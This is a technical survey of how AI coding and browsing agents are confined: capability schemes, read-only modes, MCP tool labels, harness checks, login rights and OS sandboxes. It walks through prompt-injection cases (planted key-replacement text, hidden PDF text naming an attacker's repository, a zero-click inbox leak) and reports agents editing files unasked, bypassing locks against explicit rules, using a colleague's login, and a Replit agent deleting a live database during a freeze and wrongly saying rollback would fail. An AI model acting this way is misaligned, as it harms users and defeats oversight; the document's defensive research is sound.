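CapScope represents a capability as a kind of effect (read, write or execute) and a test *φ* that accepts or rejects the arguments. The main agent can give a helper a capability with test *φ′* only if the task's maximum includes one for the same effect with a test *φ* such that

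*φ′*(*a*) ⇒ *φ*(*a*) for every argument *a*.

It can therefore narrow write permission from the whole source folder to one file, but can't do the reverse. The harness also splits compound commands and checks each part, so permission to run the tests doesn't cover another command attached to the test command.

Bouras and colleagues give an example of why the helpers need separate permissions. A project's tests print an official-looking notice with instructions to replace a signing key in a source file. The replacement key is the attacker's. The agent's task is a repair that requires changes to source files, so a single policy for the whole task would also permit the key change. CapScope lets the helper that runs the tests read and execute but not write, and a different helper makes the repair.

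The experiment used five small Python repairs, with instructions planted in one of five places: the project's README, an instruction file for agents, a skill file (a reusable set of instructions), a source comment, or the test output. Each combination of repair and location had three trials, for a total of 75 runs under each set of permissions. All runs used the model qwen3.5-flash.

| Permissions | Attack took effect | Repair succeeded | Mean time |
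| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No added restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One policy written for the task | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The list of forbidden actions hardly helped, because the planted text contained instructions for actions that could be normal in another task, such as running a project script. A single policy tailored to the task ruled out some of those actions. Most of the improvement came with CapScope, even though its model still requested the attacker's action in 34 of the 75 runs.

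All three successful attacks came through the agent instruction file, which the harness loads automatically. Bouras and colleagues describe two ways an attack can succeed. A helper may have broader permissions than its job requires, or the planted text may influence how the main agent describes the job, and therefore which permissions the helper receives. The second is a problem with the handoff, because an agent that has read untrusted text still determines how authority is divided, although it can't exceed the maximum.

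Two of CapScope's seven failed repairs happened because the initial prediction left out permission to edit the source. In two others, a helper without write permission proposed the right fix, but the main agent did not pass it to a helper that could make the change. In the last three, the tests passed but the run hit the time limit. Much of the extra time probably came from the model repeating requests that the harness had refused. The model requested the attacker's action in 34 runs, and in 27 of them it did so more than once.

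These results are encouraging, but they come from five small projects and one model. The study did not test malicious file names, which the predicting model would see. CapScope also cannot control what an approved command does once it starts. Running a test suite, for example, runs the project's code, which an attacker may have written, so the agent still needs a sandbox.

### IntentCap and the wrong repository

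CapScope checks whether an agent may make a call, but not where each argument came from. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) shows why that can matter. A user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs, save them as spreadsheets, and open one issue (a report or request) in a particular GitHub repository. Hidden text in a PDF names the attacker's repository instead. The user did ask for an issue, and both repositories are on the same permitted website, so a list of allowed tools or sites would not catch the substitution. The agent could also substitute the wrong repository by accident if it mistook a table heading for the repository's name.

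Their system, IntentCap, gives each field of an action one rightful source.

| Source | What it may supply |
| --- | --- |
| The user's request | The goal, the chosen files, the destinations and any approvals |
| Workflow instructions | The procedure to follow |
| Tool descriptions | How to call the tool and which credentials it uses |
| Results from tools and files | Observed values, such as the contents of a table |

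A language model drafts a short-lived, single-use permission for one issue in the user's repository. Before the call runs, ordinary code looks for evidence for each field. For the repository field, the evidence must be a passage in the user's message that names the repository. The call to the attacker's repository fails because the user's message doesn't name it. The text of the issue may draw on the PDFs because the user asked for their contents.

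IntentCap requires the repository's name to be a copy of something the user wrote, instead of tracing everything that might have influenced the name. This is a practical version of the Multics rule for pointers.

Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 security-relevant events from AgentDojo and three other benchmarks, and IntentCap accepted no unsafe action. It also covered all 3,813 legitimate actions in a separate test of usefulness. When they treated all four sources as a single trusted source, the checker wrongly accepted 3,593 of the 3,823 events it should have refused, or 94%. Merging particular pairs of sources led to false acceptance rates between 43% and 50%.

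The 94% figure shows how heavily the checker relies on its source labels, not how often an attack would succeed against a working agent. Zheng and colleagues did not measure attack success from start to finish or test adaptive attacks. An adaptive attacker would probably target the labels, since a passage wrongly labelled as the user's own words could authorise a destination. The prototype refuses to take destinations or approvals from text whose source is unclear, such as a document that the user pastes into a message.

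### Attacks that stay within the permission

The remaining attacks work without changing the target. Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016), in *On Access Control, Capabilities, Their Equivalence, and Confused Deputy Attacks*, proved that capabilities cannot prevent every confused deputy attack. *Full Provenance on the COSS Causal Axis* (2026) explains that a capability stops an attacker from supplying the reference to an object, but the attacker may still control a value that the deputy writes using its own, legitimate reference. In Hardy's case, a user who could never name STAT could still distort the statistics in it by compiling thousands of pointless programs. Likewise, an attacker could get the wrong hotel into an email that still goes to the right companion.

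Rajani, Garg and Rezk's remedy is to track everything that influenced a value, including indirect influences such as untrusted data that determines whether the program writes anything. CaMeL, an agent design that separates planning from the handling of untrusted data, combines capabilities with this kind of tracking.

Capabilities have a similar limit in preventing leaks. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) presents a system whose capabilities specify which kinds of data an agent may move, what it may do with them, where it may send them and for what purpose. The paper proves that no such system can prevent every leak if it ignores the content and quantity of what the agent sends, and if outsiders can see a permitted destination. For example, a code-review agent may have permission to post comments based on confidential material. If a harmless comment and one that reveals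 a secret carry the same labels and go to the same place, the system must allow both or neither.

In a test with 90 multi-turn runs, DelegateGuard reduced the leakage rate from 84.4% to 20%, and the agents still completed all their tasks. Stopping the remaining leaks would require inspecting the messages themselves. That brings back the problem of judging text, though only for messages sent to the few destinations outsiders can see.

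### The work of writing permissions

A coarse mode can allow the agent to pay, but a capability for the same step has to specify the hotel, the amount, the number of payments and an expiry time, and each value needs a trustworthy source. Rules this detailed have been hard to maintain in operating systems. Watson and colleagues note that SELinux, a Linux security system, supports very precise rules, but people write broad ones because they take less work. For example, Fedora Linux's policy for the Chromium browser let the browser's sandboxed processes read every file in the main settings directory.

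Capsicum avoids a separate policy by putting the restrictions in the program's own code. This took only about 100 lines for Chromium, which already ran its risky parts in separate processes. The compression program gzip had no such division and needed 409 new lines, about 16% more code. The sandboxed version seemed faster until Watson and colleagues noticed that it wasn't receiving the user's chosen compression level. Splitting a program, like splitting an agent's work between modes, also means deciding what information to pass to the next part.

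Choosing permissions is harder for agents because each request may need a new set. CapScope has a model choose them, and the model sometimes grants too little or too much. IntentCap relies on users to make structured choices, while ScopeGate and DelegateGuard rely on operators to prepare lists or templates. With any of these approaches, the harness can enforce the permissions perfectly without correcting mistakes in them.

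The effort is easiest to justify when the user names the target at the start, as with the travelling companion or the GitHub repository. The harness can then fix the target before the agent reads anything, with little extra work for the user. But when the agent finds a hotel by browsing, the hotel's name comes from material that strangers wrote. The agent can start browsing in a coarse read-only mode, but the harness has to withhold the payment capability until the user has chosen a hotel and a price.

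## What counts as read-only

Even a coarse read-only mode for browsing depends on what its designer means by reading. "Read-only" can refer to three different guarantees. No change means the agent leaves files, accounts and other systems as it found them. No disclosure means nothing private reaches an outsider. No after-effects means nothing the agent reads now affects what it does later.

Taken literally, no disclosure is very strict. Let *x* be the user's private data and *o*(*x*) everything an outsider can observe while the agent works, such as the requests that reach a hotel's server. The agent discloses nothing only if

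*o*(*x*) = *o*(*x′*) for any two sets of private data *x* and *x′*.

An agent doing the hotel task has to break this rule, because it can't look up prices without sending the user's dates. The user doesn't mind that, so a workable rule has to specify which facts the agent may send and to whom.

Reading should have some after-effects, since the agent compares hotels to decide which one to book. Jarmak (2026) points out in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that retrieving material has little value unless it influences the answer. A model therefore can't recognise hostile text by asking whether the text affected its behaviour. A more realistic aim is to let a web page supply facts, such as a price, but not control the agent's actions.

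Ordinary operations do rather badly against the three promises:

| Operation | No change? | No disclosure? | No after-effects? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading a local file | Yes, apart from details such as the time of last access | Yes if the model runs locally; otherwise its provider receives the text | No, the text enters the context |
| Web request with data in its address | Usually, but that depends on the site | No, the site receives the address | No, the page enters the context |
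| Database query | Usually, but some queries lock records or run code that writes | Depends on who operates the database | No, the records may contain planted text |
| Running a test suite | No, tests are programs and can change whatever their permissions allow | No, unless a sandbox blocks the network | No, the output enters the context and files may remain |
| Saving a note to memory | No, it changes the agent's own store | Yes, if the store is private | No, the note exists to affect later sessions |

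In an example setup for unattended runs of Claude Code, Anthropic permits the test command separately from reading, although programmers may think of running tests as a way of looking at a project.

A saved note is easy to overlook because it changes nothing outside the agent. Suppose text on a hotel's page leads the agent to record that the user prefers that hotel. The harness may load the note months later, in a session where the agent can make payments. A strict read-only mode should block writes to memory, or at least hold new notes until the user has seen them.

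### The web's safe methods

Every web request has a method, which specifies the kind of action the sender wants. GET retrieves a page, POST submits something such as an order, and DELETE removes something. The current standard, *HTTP Semantics* (RFC 9110; Fielding and colleagues, 2022), classes GET and three other methods as safe. It defines safe methods as "essentially read-only", meaning the sender neither requests nor expects any change on the server.

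The distinction lets people run programs that fetch pages automatically, such as search engine crawlers, without fear of doing harm. It also lets software restrict the unsafe methods when handling untrusted content. It seems to offer a ready-made rule for a browsing mode, which is to allow GET and block POST and DELETE.

But the definition depends on what the sender asked for, not on every effect of the request. Fielding and colleagues give the example of a server that logs each request, which might eventually fill the disk and crash the server. Another example is a click on an advertisement, which charges the advertiser. Both requests still count as safe because the sender did not request the side effect and "cannot be held accountable for it". This is a sensible way to assign blame, but it doesn't protect users from losing data.

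Some sites put the action in the address itself, as in "page?do=delete". The standard requires the site's owner to disable such an action when the request is a GET, but nothing enforces this. A browser or harness can inspect only the address and the method, not the server code that will handle them.

### Google Web Accelerator

In 2005 Google offered Web Accelerator, a program that sped up browsing by prefetching, which meant requesting the pages behind the links on the user's screen before the user clicked them. Jason Fried (2005), in *Google Web Accelerator*, described the effect on Backpack, an online organiser from the software company 37signals. Users reported that their Backpack pages were disappearing. The accelerator was following every link, including the ones marked "delete this", and ignoring the confirmation boxes that a person would have seen.

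In *Fighting RFCs with RFCs*, Willison (2005) noted that the accelerator was doing this inside password-protected applications. Crawlers had already caused similar trouble on public wikis by following links that reverted pages to old versions. But crawlers couldn't log in, while the accelerator worked from the user's own browser and could follow any link the user could see. One commenter on Fried's post had lost sales leads from a company database. Another couldn't use webmail because the accelerator followed the sign-out link after every sign-in.

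Developers disagreed about who was at fault. In *Google's Accelerator in need of a recall*, Fried's colleague Heinemeier Hansson wanted Google to withdraw the program. The standard at the time said that GET requests "SHOULD NOT" do anything except retrieve, but under Fried's post he argued that many developers had read this as advice and thought a login page was a good enough reason to depart from it. Many replies blamed the sites instead. One developer who had defended the sites changed their mind because a malicious page could use a visitor's login to trigger the same links without any accelerator. According to Bicking's *Google at it again*, the problem later returned in a new version of the program.

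An agent that may send any GET request can change data by following a link, as the accelerator did, and strangers can choose some of the links it follows. For example, the user's inbox may hold a confirmation of an earlier hotel booking with a one-click cancellation link. An agent that opens links in emails to compare offers could cancel a room the user wanted to keep. Browsing without the user's logins would have prevented the Backpack deletions, but it might not prevent this cancellation, because a one-click link often carries its own authorisation in the address, which makes it a kind of capability.

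Allowing only GET also blocks some harmless reading, because sites often use POST for searches too long to fit in an address. IETF's *The HTTP QUERY Method* (2025) proposed a method for these cases. A QUERY request carries the search in its body, as a POST request does, but is defined as safe. http.dev's *HTTP Methods* now lists the method as RFC 10008. A harness could allow QUERY in a browsing mode, but would still rely on the site's owner to follow the convention.

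### How reading leaks data

A request to read something also sends information to whoever holds it. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that opening a link sends the site the full address, which sites commonly log. If an attacker plants text that gets an agent to request an address containing private data, the attacker can read that data in the log. The user may not notice, because the agent can make the request in the background while loading an image or previewing a link.

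The security company Radware (2025) found a flaw of this kind in ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that reads web pages and connected accounts and writes a report. Radware showed that an attacker could extract sensitive data from a user's inbox by sending one email. The user didn't have to open the email or click anything. The data left from OpenAI's servers, so the user's employer would have seen no trace on its own network. Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI notified Radware of the fix on 3 September. The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent* adds that Radware had not seen anyone exploit the flaw in real attacks.

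The leak did not require the agent to edit a file or send an email, so a mode that only blocked changes would not have stopped it. Checking the agent's answers wouldn't have helped much either. *Silent Egress* (2026) measured similar leaks in a local test where the agent previewed links automatically. The attacks caused an unintended outgoing request about 89% of the time, and checks on the visible answer missed 95% of the successful attacks. The 89% figure is for that test setup, not for any commercial product.

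It is also harder to check that a mode discloses nothing than that it changes nothing, because disclosure depends on how tools combine. If no tool in a mode changes anything, no sequence of calls to those tools does. But a tool that only reads an inbox and a tool that opens web pages without access to private data can leak the inbox when used together, though each is harmless alone.

Model Context Protocol (2026), the project behind an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools, makes the same point about a tool that searches email. It cites what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. The hotel agent's browsing mode has all three, even though it can't send email or submit forms.

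OpenAI's defence limits which addresses an agent may fetch without asking. A crawler with no access to users' conversations records addresses that are already public, and the agent may fetch any of these. For other addresses, the system tells the agent to try another site or warns the user. OpenAI also applies this check to searches and page visits in Deep Research. The company decided that a list of trusted sites would not be enough, because a trusted site can redirect a request to an untrusted one. Strict lists also cause so many false alarms that people learn to click through the warnings.

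This rule works well for reading articles because the harness can apply it without judging any text. It works less well for hotel prices, since an address that includes the user's dates may never have appeared in public. An attacker can also still learn up to 10 bits of information if they can influence which of 1,024 public pages the agent opens and see which one it chose. OpenAI claims only that the check prevents quiet leaks through the address itself, not that the pages are trustworthy.

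### How products draw the line

The coding assistant Continue has a plan mode that its documentation calls read-only. According to Continue's *What is Plan mode?*, the agent can't edit files or run terminal commands, including those that run a test suite. It can still fetch web pages and use every tool the user has connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The documentation says the agent cannot "make any system changes", but a connected tool might send email or delete a customer's record. The mode isn't read-only if the user has connected such a tool. Claude Code, by contrast, lets the agent run some shell commands while it plans.

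A harness could sort the connected tools by their labels. MCP lets a tool's author attach four hints: whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is harmless, and whether it deals with outside systems. Programs most often use these hints to decide when to ask the user for approval. For example, a program might skip the question for a tool labeled read-only.

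The hints enforce nothing, and Model Context Protocol acknowledges that a server can label a tool read-only "and delete your files anyway". *Class ToolAnnotations*, the documentation for one of its software kits, says that programs should never base decisions about tool use on labels from untrusted servers. Anyone who needs a guarantee has to use something like a sandbox or network controls.

Even an accurate read-only label means only that a tool changes nothing. A tool that fetches web pages can qualify for the label and so run without approval, even though it can also leak the inbox. The hint about outside systems is more useful here, because a harness could use it to block such tools once the agent has read private data. Model Context Protocol also discusses a possible label for tools that return untrusted material. After such a tool ran, the harness could treat the whole session as tainted,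 meaning exposed to an untrusted source, and ask for approval more often.

Many tools have no labels. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) examined 98,291 tools on remote servers in the official MCP registry. It found that 26.0% had no labels and 39.9% had the same four: read-only, non-destructive, safe to repeat and connected to outside systems. The researchers did not call any of the tools, so the results don't show how many labels are accurate. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) took a random sample of servers from the registry and found that 58.8% of 2,766 tools had no labels. The first study covered only remote servers that responded, which may explain some of the difference.

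MCP's default is to treat an unlabelled tool as capable of destructive changes. A read-only mode that followed this default would exclude between a quarter and well over half of the tools in these samples, probably including many harmless ones, but ignoring it would admit tools whose effects nobody has described. Programs vary in how strictly they follow the default.

### Separate limits for reading and writing

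Jarmak argues that designers should decide read and write access separately. A read-only default limits what an agent can change, but its output may still leak anything it can read. Giving the agent as little as possible to read also causes problems. In one practitioner's account of a year of internal deployments, agents with very narrow permissions made decisions from partial information, while broad permissions let small mistakes have large consequences.

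Jarmak gives the example of an agent that diagnoses a failed software release. It can read the deployment settings, the logs, the running version and health check results, but it can't start a release or delete anything. To return to an earlier version, it submits a proposal naming the service, the version and the expected effect. A person or a separate policy check authorises that one operation, and the permission expires after the call.

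The direct evidence for this design is two self-reported accounts, and Jarmak found no controlled comparison. But the case for separating read access from permission to act depends little on such data, because an agent needs to read the logs to find the fault and can do so without permission to change anything.

In the hotel booking, the write limit for browsing is simple, because the agent should change nothing. The read limit takes more thought, because the agent needs to see the hotel offers but not the rest of the inbox, and which days are free but not what the user's appointments are. A read limit that is too tight can also cause mistakes. If the harness shows the agent only emails from hotels, the agent will miss a message from the travelling companion moving the trip by a week, and could book the wrong dates even with no attacker involved.

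The designer also has to limit what the agent sends out, for example by splitting the task into two steps. The step that reads the inbox has no web access, and the step that opens hotel pages receives only the city, the dates and the number of guests. Planted text on a hotel's page then can't leak the inbox, because the step that opens the page never receives the inbox contents. Planted text in an email could still make the agent pass on the wrong city or dates, but it couldn't make the agent contact an attacker's server directly.

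An agent can be given more write access without more read access. In the transacting mode, for example, it can spend money but can read less than in the browsing mode.

Jarmak recommends checking that prohibited changes fail and that a temporary permission allows the intended action but not similar destructive ones. These tests cover only writing, so a browsing mode also needs tests for reading and sending. A tester could put a made-up secret in the inbox, then check that the harness blocks attempts to open an unrelated email or to fetch a web address that contains the secret.

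## How a read-only mode is imposed

The weakest way to impose a read-only mode is to tell the model not to change anything. A stronger way is to have the harness remove the tools that make changes or refuse calls to them. The designer can also give the agent an account without write rights, or have the operating system block writes by every program the agent starts.

Security engineers compare these mechanisms with an ideal called a reference monitor, a component that checks every action against a policy and that the agent cannot alter or bypass. An instruction to the model is not a reference monitor because it does not check actions. The other methods can come close for the actions they cover, but each relies on something different.

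| Method | In the hotel booking | What has to be trustworthy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Telling the model | The prompt forbids sending email and editing the calendar | The model, even after it has read the offers |
| Removing or refusing tools | The harness rejects any call to the email-sending tool | The harness and its information about what each tool does |
| An identity without write rights | The agent's login to the mail server can only read | The mail server, and the absence of a stronger login within reach |
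| Operating-system limits | Programs the agent starts can't change the user's files or reach unlisted sites | The kernel and the people who configured the limits |

Harness rules, account rights and operating-system limits combine well, because each can only take actions away. Let *P(m)* be the calls the harness runs in mode *m*, *S* the calls that outside services accept from the agent's login, and *O* the calls the operating system lets through. The agent can then carry out only the calls in

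*P(m)* ∩ *S* ∩ *O*.

This formula omits instructions to the model because they change the context *C(m)*, which affects the calls the model is likely to choose but not the calls it can make.

### Telling the model

Written instructions are probably the most common method. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) reports a search of 10,008 public code repositories that found 6,145 files configuring coding agents. Fewer than 1% of these files declared any limit on permissions, compared with 33% of the files that configure GitHub's automation service. The comparison is rough because the search program was fragile and found only 31 genuine declarations. Teams may keep their limits in settings outside the repository.

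Agents can overstep what a user wants even when no attacker is involved. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) took 100 real coding sessions and cut each one off partway. To continue each session, another model played the user and made up the tools' output, while Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra or DeepSeek V4 Pro played the agent. Starting from a real session made the test hard to recognise, and none of the three models ever said outright that it was being tested.

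In one scenario, the user asked only "how" and "why" questions and never requested a change. GPT-5.6 Terra edited files anyway in 6% of sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15% and Kimi K3 in 31%. In one session, the user asked Kimi K3 why it had chosen to handle a failure in a particular way, and it responded by editing three files.

A language model judged these transcripts, but it was unreliable on this scenario. A person who checked ten of them agreed with seven of its judgments. Weighted to the full set of sessions, the judge's precision was 0.55, meaning the person would have accepted about 55% of the edits it flagged. In all three disagreements, the agent had edited only comments or documentation, which the person did not count as a change. A read-only mode should forbid those edits too, so the judge's stricter count is probably more relevant here, though ten transcripts are little evidence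 for either view.

In another scenario, the task required an edit to a file that turned out to be locked. The models worked around the lock in 87% to 94% of sessions. A model might take the lock for a fault it should repair, so this alone doesn't show disobedience. Lim and Neo therefore repeated the sessions with an explicit rule in the project's instructions against editing or unlocking read-only files. With the rule in place, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro never worked around the lock, while Kimi K3 still did in 13% of sessions. In one of these, Kimi K3 called the rule "a hard constraint" in its written reasoning before looking for a way around it. The judge was more reliable on this scenario, and the person agreed with it on all eight transcripts they could decide.

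A clear rule is therefore worth writing, but how much it helps depends on the model. A lock that the agent's own account can remove is also little more than an instruction. The experiment used simulated files and no Claude models, and nobody tried to persuade the agents to break the rule.

### Instructions under attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that around the release of GPT-3.5, developers were already trying to impose modes by putting lines such as "browsing: disable" in the prompt, and that attackers quickly learned to override these lines with text that claimed the opposite.

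Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 newer defences. Some protect against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker. They include carefully written prompts, extra training for the model, and detectors for hostile text. For most of them, the originally reported attack success rate was near zero. The researchers' programs proposed an attack, scored the target's response and used the score to write a better attack. More than 500 people also attacked the defences in an online contest. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

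Two of the defences resemble what a designer might do to keep an agent in browsing mode. Spotlighting uses special markers to set trusted text apart, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. On AgentDojo, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an adaptive search succeeded over 95% of the time against both defences. People in the contest found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. Repeating the user's request does little good if the planted text presents the attacker's task as a necessary step in fulfilling that request.

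Models from late 2026 resist prompt injection better, but still not reliably. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model was Gemini 4 Argon, which was also the strongest attacker. It resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could query it 150 times, and 66% at the largest budget tested. Nasr and colleagues used a different test, so their figures can't be compared directly with these.

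*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defences with more than 20,000 adaptive attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked secrets. A simple check in application code, which inspected each answer before the user received it, prevented any leaks in 15,000 attacks. This result supports the use of ordinary code, but it does not show that a read-only mode built that way would work as well, because finding a known secret in an answer is much easier than recognising every harmful write.

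*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that current confidence in defences outside the model, such as permission checks, is premature because researchers have mostly tested these against fixed attacks too. Ma and colleagues did use rewritten injections, and some defences still gave protection, especially those that work on the whole system instead of the prompt. Some protection is to be expected even without benchmark results. A harness that compares a tool's name with a list never interprets the planted text, so the text can't change the result of the check. An adaptive attacker has to look for harmful uses of the tools that remain on the list.

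### A rules file and a gate

To compare written rules with enforced ones, Dhuri (2026, *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*) gave coding agents a one-page rules file and placed a gate between them and a simulated web service. The gate was ordinary code that blocked and logged every request on a fixed list.

Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode (running a DeepSeek model) each worked on tasks that gave them a chance to break a rule. In some, the approved route rejected the agent's request, but an old route marked "do not use" would have worked. Others offered a destructive shortcut or contained a planted instruction to send an access token to another address. Dhuri switched off the agents' own permission prompts, so the results don't cover them.

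The agents attempted a forbidden request in 5 of the 90 steps behind the gate (3 of the 45 without the rules file and 2 of the 45 with it). OpenCode was the agent in all five steps, and the gate blocked every forbidden request.

The plan was to run the agents both with and without the gate, but because of an error in Dhuri's script, the group with the rules file and the group with no file ran only with the gate. The results therefore don't show how often these agents would have succeeded on their own, or whether the rules file would have stopped them. A third group had a neutral file with no relevant rules and ran without the gate. In that group, a forbidden request reached the service in 7 of 45 runs, and the service refused it in three of those seven.

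Dhuri did find a hint that the file influenced OpenCode. In one test without the file, the agent used an access token it had found in the project in all five runs. With the file, the token did not reach the service in any of five runs, though the gate had to block one attempt.

The file also lowered Codex's score on hidden tests of its ordinary coding work from 99.0% to 67.7%, because Codex applied one of the rules more widely than intended. Scores changed by less than 2.5 points for the three other agents in that part of the study, including Gemini CLI.

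The gate blocked five attempts, which is a small test, and no attacker was adapting to it. It also depended on Dhuri being able to list the forbidden requests in advance. Such a list is easy to write for a rule like "send no email" but much harder for "do nothing the user would regret".

### Removing or refusing tools

A harness can apply a rule like Dhuri's to every tool call. It can leave a forbidden tool off the list that the model receives, or keep the tool on the list and refuse the calls. Removing the tool prevents the model from wasting steps on it. Refusing calls lets the harness inspect the arguments and allow some uses of a tool but not others. Refusing calls also leaves the start of the prompt unchanged when the mode changes, which saves computation.

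*Agentao* combines the two. The program that embeds the agent, called the host, can shorten the list of tools, but the harness checks every call whether or not the model was supposed to know about the tool. Its four modes work as follows:

| Mode | What the harness allows | What it refuses or asks about |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read-only | Reading and searching | Refuses every tool not marked read-only |
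| Workspace-write | Controlled edits to the project's files | Asks about broad shell or network actions, refuses destructive commands |
| Full-access | Ordinary tools | Still refuses the most dangerous actions |
| Plan | Planning and safe inspection | Refuses writes to files and memory, and changes to tasks |

For each call, the harness decides whether to allow it, refuse it or ask for confirmation. It goes through these checks in order and stops at the first that gives an answer:

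1. Refuse the call if it is one of a fixed set of unsafe actions.
2. In read-only mode, refuse it if the tool is not marked read-only.
3. Refuse it if it breaks a restriction set for this particular run.
4. Follow the host's own rules if one of them matches.
5. Follow the rules of the current mode if one of them matches.
6. If nothing has matched, ask for confirmation if the tool requires it, and otherwise allow the call.

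Suppose the hotel agent is in read-only mode and its model requests a new calendar event. The calendar tool isn't marked read-only, so the harness refuses the call at step 2. The model then receives a message that the call was refused, with an instruction not to try to reach the same result another way. The model might not follow that instruction, but the refusal doesn't depend on it.

The order of the checks can change whether a request is allowed. In plan mode, the same request passes step 2, which applies only to read-only mode. If plan mode's restrictions belong to step 5, the harness checks the host's rules first, and a general rule that allows calendar tools would let it create the event. A designer who wants plan mode to be strict should therefore put its restrictions ahead of the host's rules.

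In this design, the harness, the host and the operating system are trusted, but the model, the content it reads and the descriptions of outside tools are not. Step 2 still relies on the read-only mark, although *Agentao* acknowledges that such marks can be wrong. The paper presents three example applications but no measurements, so there is no evidence yet of how often the checks are wrong or how much they slow the agent down.

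### Plan mode in Claude Code

It can be hard to tell from the outside which method a product uses. One example is Claude Code's plan mode, in which the agent studies a project and proposes changes before making them. For *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?*, the programmer Armin Ronacher (2025) examined the mode's prompts and tools in December 2025. He found that it mainly added text to the context, though he had expected it to make the tools read-only. The added text was a fairly short message with an instruction not to make any edits, followed by recurring reminders. The tools for editing files were still there, and Ronacher found no other enforcement.

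The editing tool had to stay available because the model writes its plan to a file. The model needs permission to edit only that file, which a harness can enforce by checking the path in each call. *P*(plan) then includes edits to the plan file but no other edits.

By September 2026, Anthropic's documentation described a stricter plan mode, in which edits stay blocked until the user approves the plan. The block doesn't apply if the user started Claude Code with "bypass permissions" available, a mode that skips nearly all checks and is meant for isolated machines. This is true even if the bypass mode is never switched on. One of the startup options makes it available without activating it, so a user who chooses that option for later convenience also weakens plan mode.

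Shell commands have separate rules because a command may read files, change them or do both. Claude Code runs commands without asking if they belong to a built-in set it considers read-only. During planning, a second model called the classifier reviews all other commands by default. Where this review isn't available, Claude Code prompts the user. If bypass mode is available in the session, commands run during planning without classifier review and, with a few exceptions, without a prompt.

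The classifier is a model that blocks commands that go beyond the user's request, target unfamiliar systems or appear to come from hostile text. These criteria don't establish whether a command changes anything. Madatha also argues that a component with unpredictable output can't be a trustworthy control on another such component. This is a good argument against relying on a classifier for a guarantee, and Anthropic says that the classifier's checks do not guarantee safety. But it seems too strong as an argument against using a classifier at all, since a second model may catch many of the first one's errors.

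In plan mode as documented, the harness blocks edits, a model or the user checks most shell commands, and reminders may still influence the rest. These controls change between versions. For a few releases in 2026, Claude Code asked the user about every command outside the read-only set during planning, even when the classifier was available. A team that depends on plan mode should test its installed version.

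Users who want a firmer limit can add deny rules, which block particular tools or commands in every mode, including bypass mode. Anthropic also distinguishes permission modes, which determine whether the agent has to ask before an action, from sandboxes, which determine what the action can reach once it runs.

### An identity without write rights

A service such as a mail server or database can enforce read-only mode itself. The designer gives the agent a read-only login, and the service refuses any write attempted with it. This works even if the harness has a fault or an attacker has taken over the model completely, because the check runs on a machine that the agent doesn't control.

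According to Fortune (2025), the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent from the AI coding platform Replit in July 2025 and had declared a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent changes to live systems. The agent reportedly deleted a live database anyway, with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he was able to recover the data.

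The agent later generated an explanation that it had panicked. A model can generate such an explanation without reliable knowledge of why it acted, so this is poor evidence of the cause. The important fact for the design is that the agent could delete the data during the freeze. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was unacceptable and "should never be possible".

Replit responded by separating the development database, which developers and the agent work on, from the one that holds live customer data. Its apps had previously used one database for both, according to a Replit announcement carried by the news aggregator PulseAugur. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* explains that changes now go to the development database and that developers have to move them to the live one themselves. Tom's Hardware quotes Masad saying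 that the separation would prevent such deletions "categorically". In Replit's database tool, the live database now opens in read-only mode.

The company also promised better rollbacks and a mode for planning without changing the code, which it later released as Plan Mode. Plan Mode would help users who remember to choose it, while the separate database protects live data in every mode, provided the agent has no other way to access that data.

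That last condition is easy to miss. If the agent finds a second login that allows the calls in *S′*, it can make any call in *S* ∪ *S′*, whatever the limits on its own login. In a third scenario from Lim and Neo, the service rejected the agent's login while a colleague's valid one lay in a nearby file. The models used the colleague's login in 1% to 6% of sessions. It is hard to judge from this how often a model that finds such a login will misuse it, because in some sessions the agent never came across the file.

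For the hotel booking, a read-only login to the mail server would prevent the browsing mode from sending email, whatever the harness does. The designer must then keep the login for acting mode somewhere the browsing agent can't read. A login can only be as narrow as the service permits, so if the mail server doesn't separate reading from sending, the harness has to block sending in browsing mode instead.

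### Operating-system limits

The operating system can restrict every program the agent runs, including programs that the harness knows nothing about. This is important for shell commands, because one approved command can start many others. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, built a test environment called Boundary-Bench that applies such limits to coding agents. Its strictest policy has three parts:

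- **Privileges:** The agent runs as an ordinary user and can't regain administrator rights.
- **Files:** The system's folders are read-only, and the agent can write only to its working, temporary and cache folders.
- **Network:** All traffic goes through a proxy that the agent can't reconfigure, which allows 205 listed domains and the agent's own provider.

Every program that the agent starts inherits these limits. Before each run, probes attempt both forbidden and permitted operations, and the run begins only if every forbidden operation fails and every permitted one succeeds. Chen and colleagues recommended the same precaution for Unix programs that drop their privileges.

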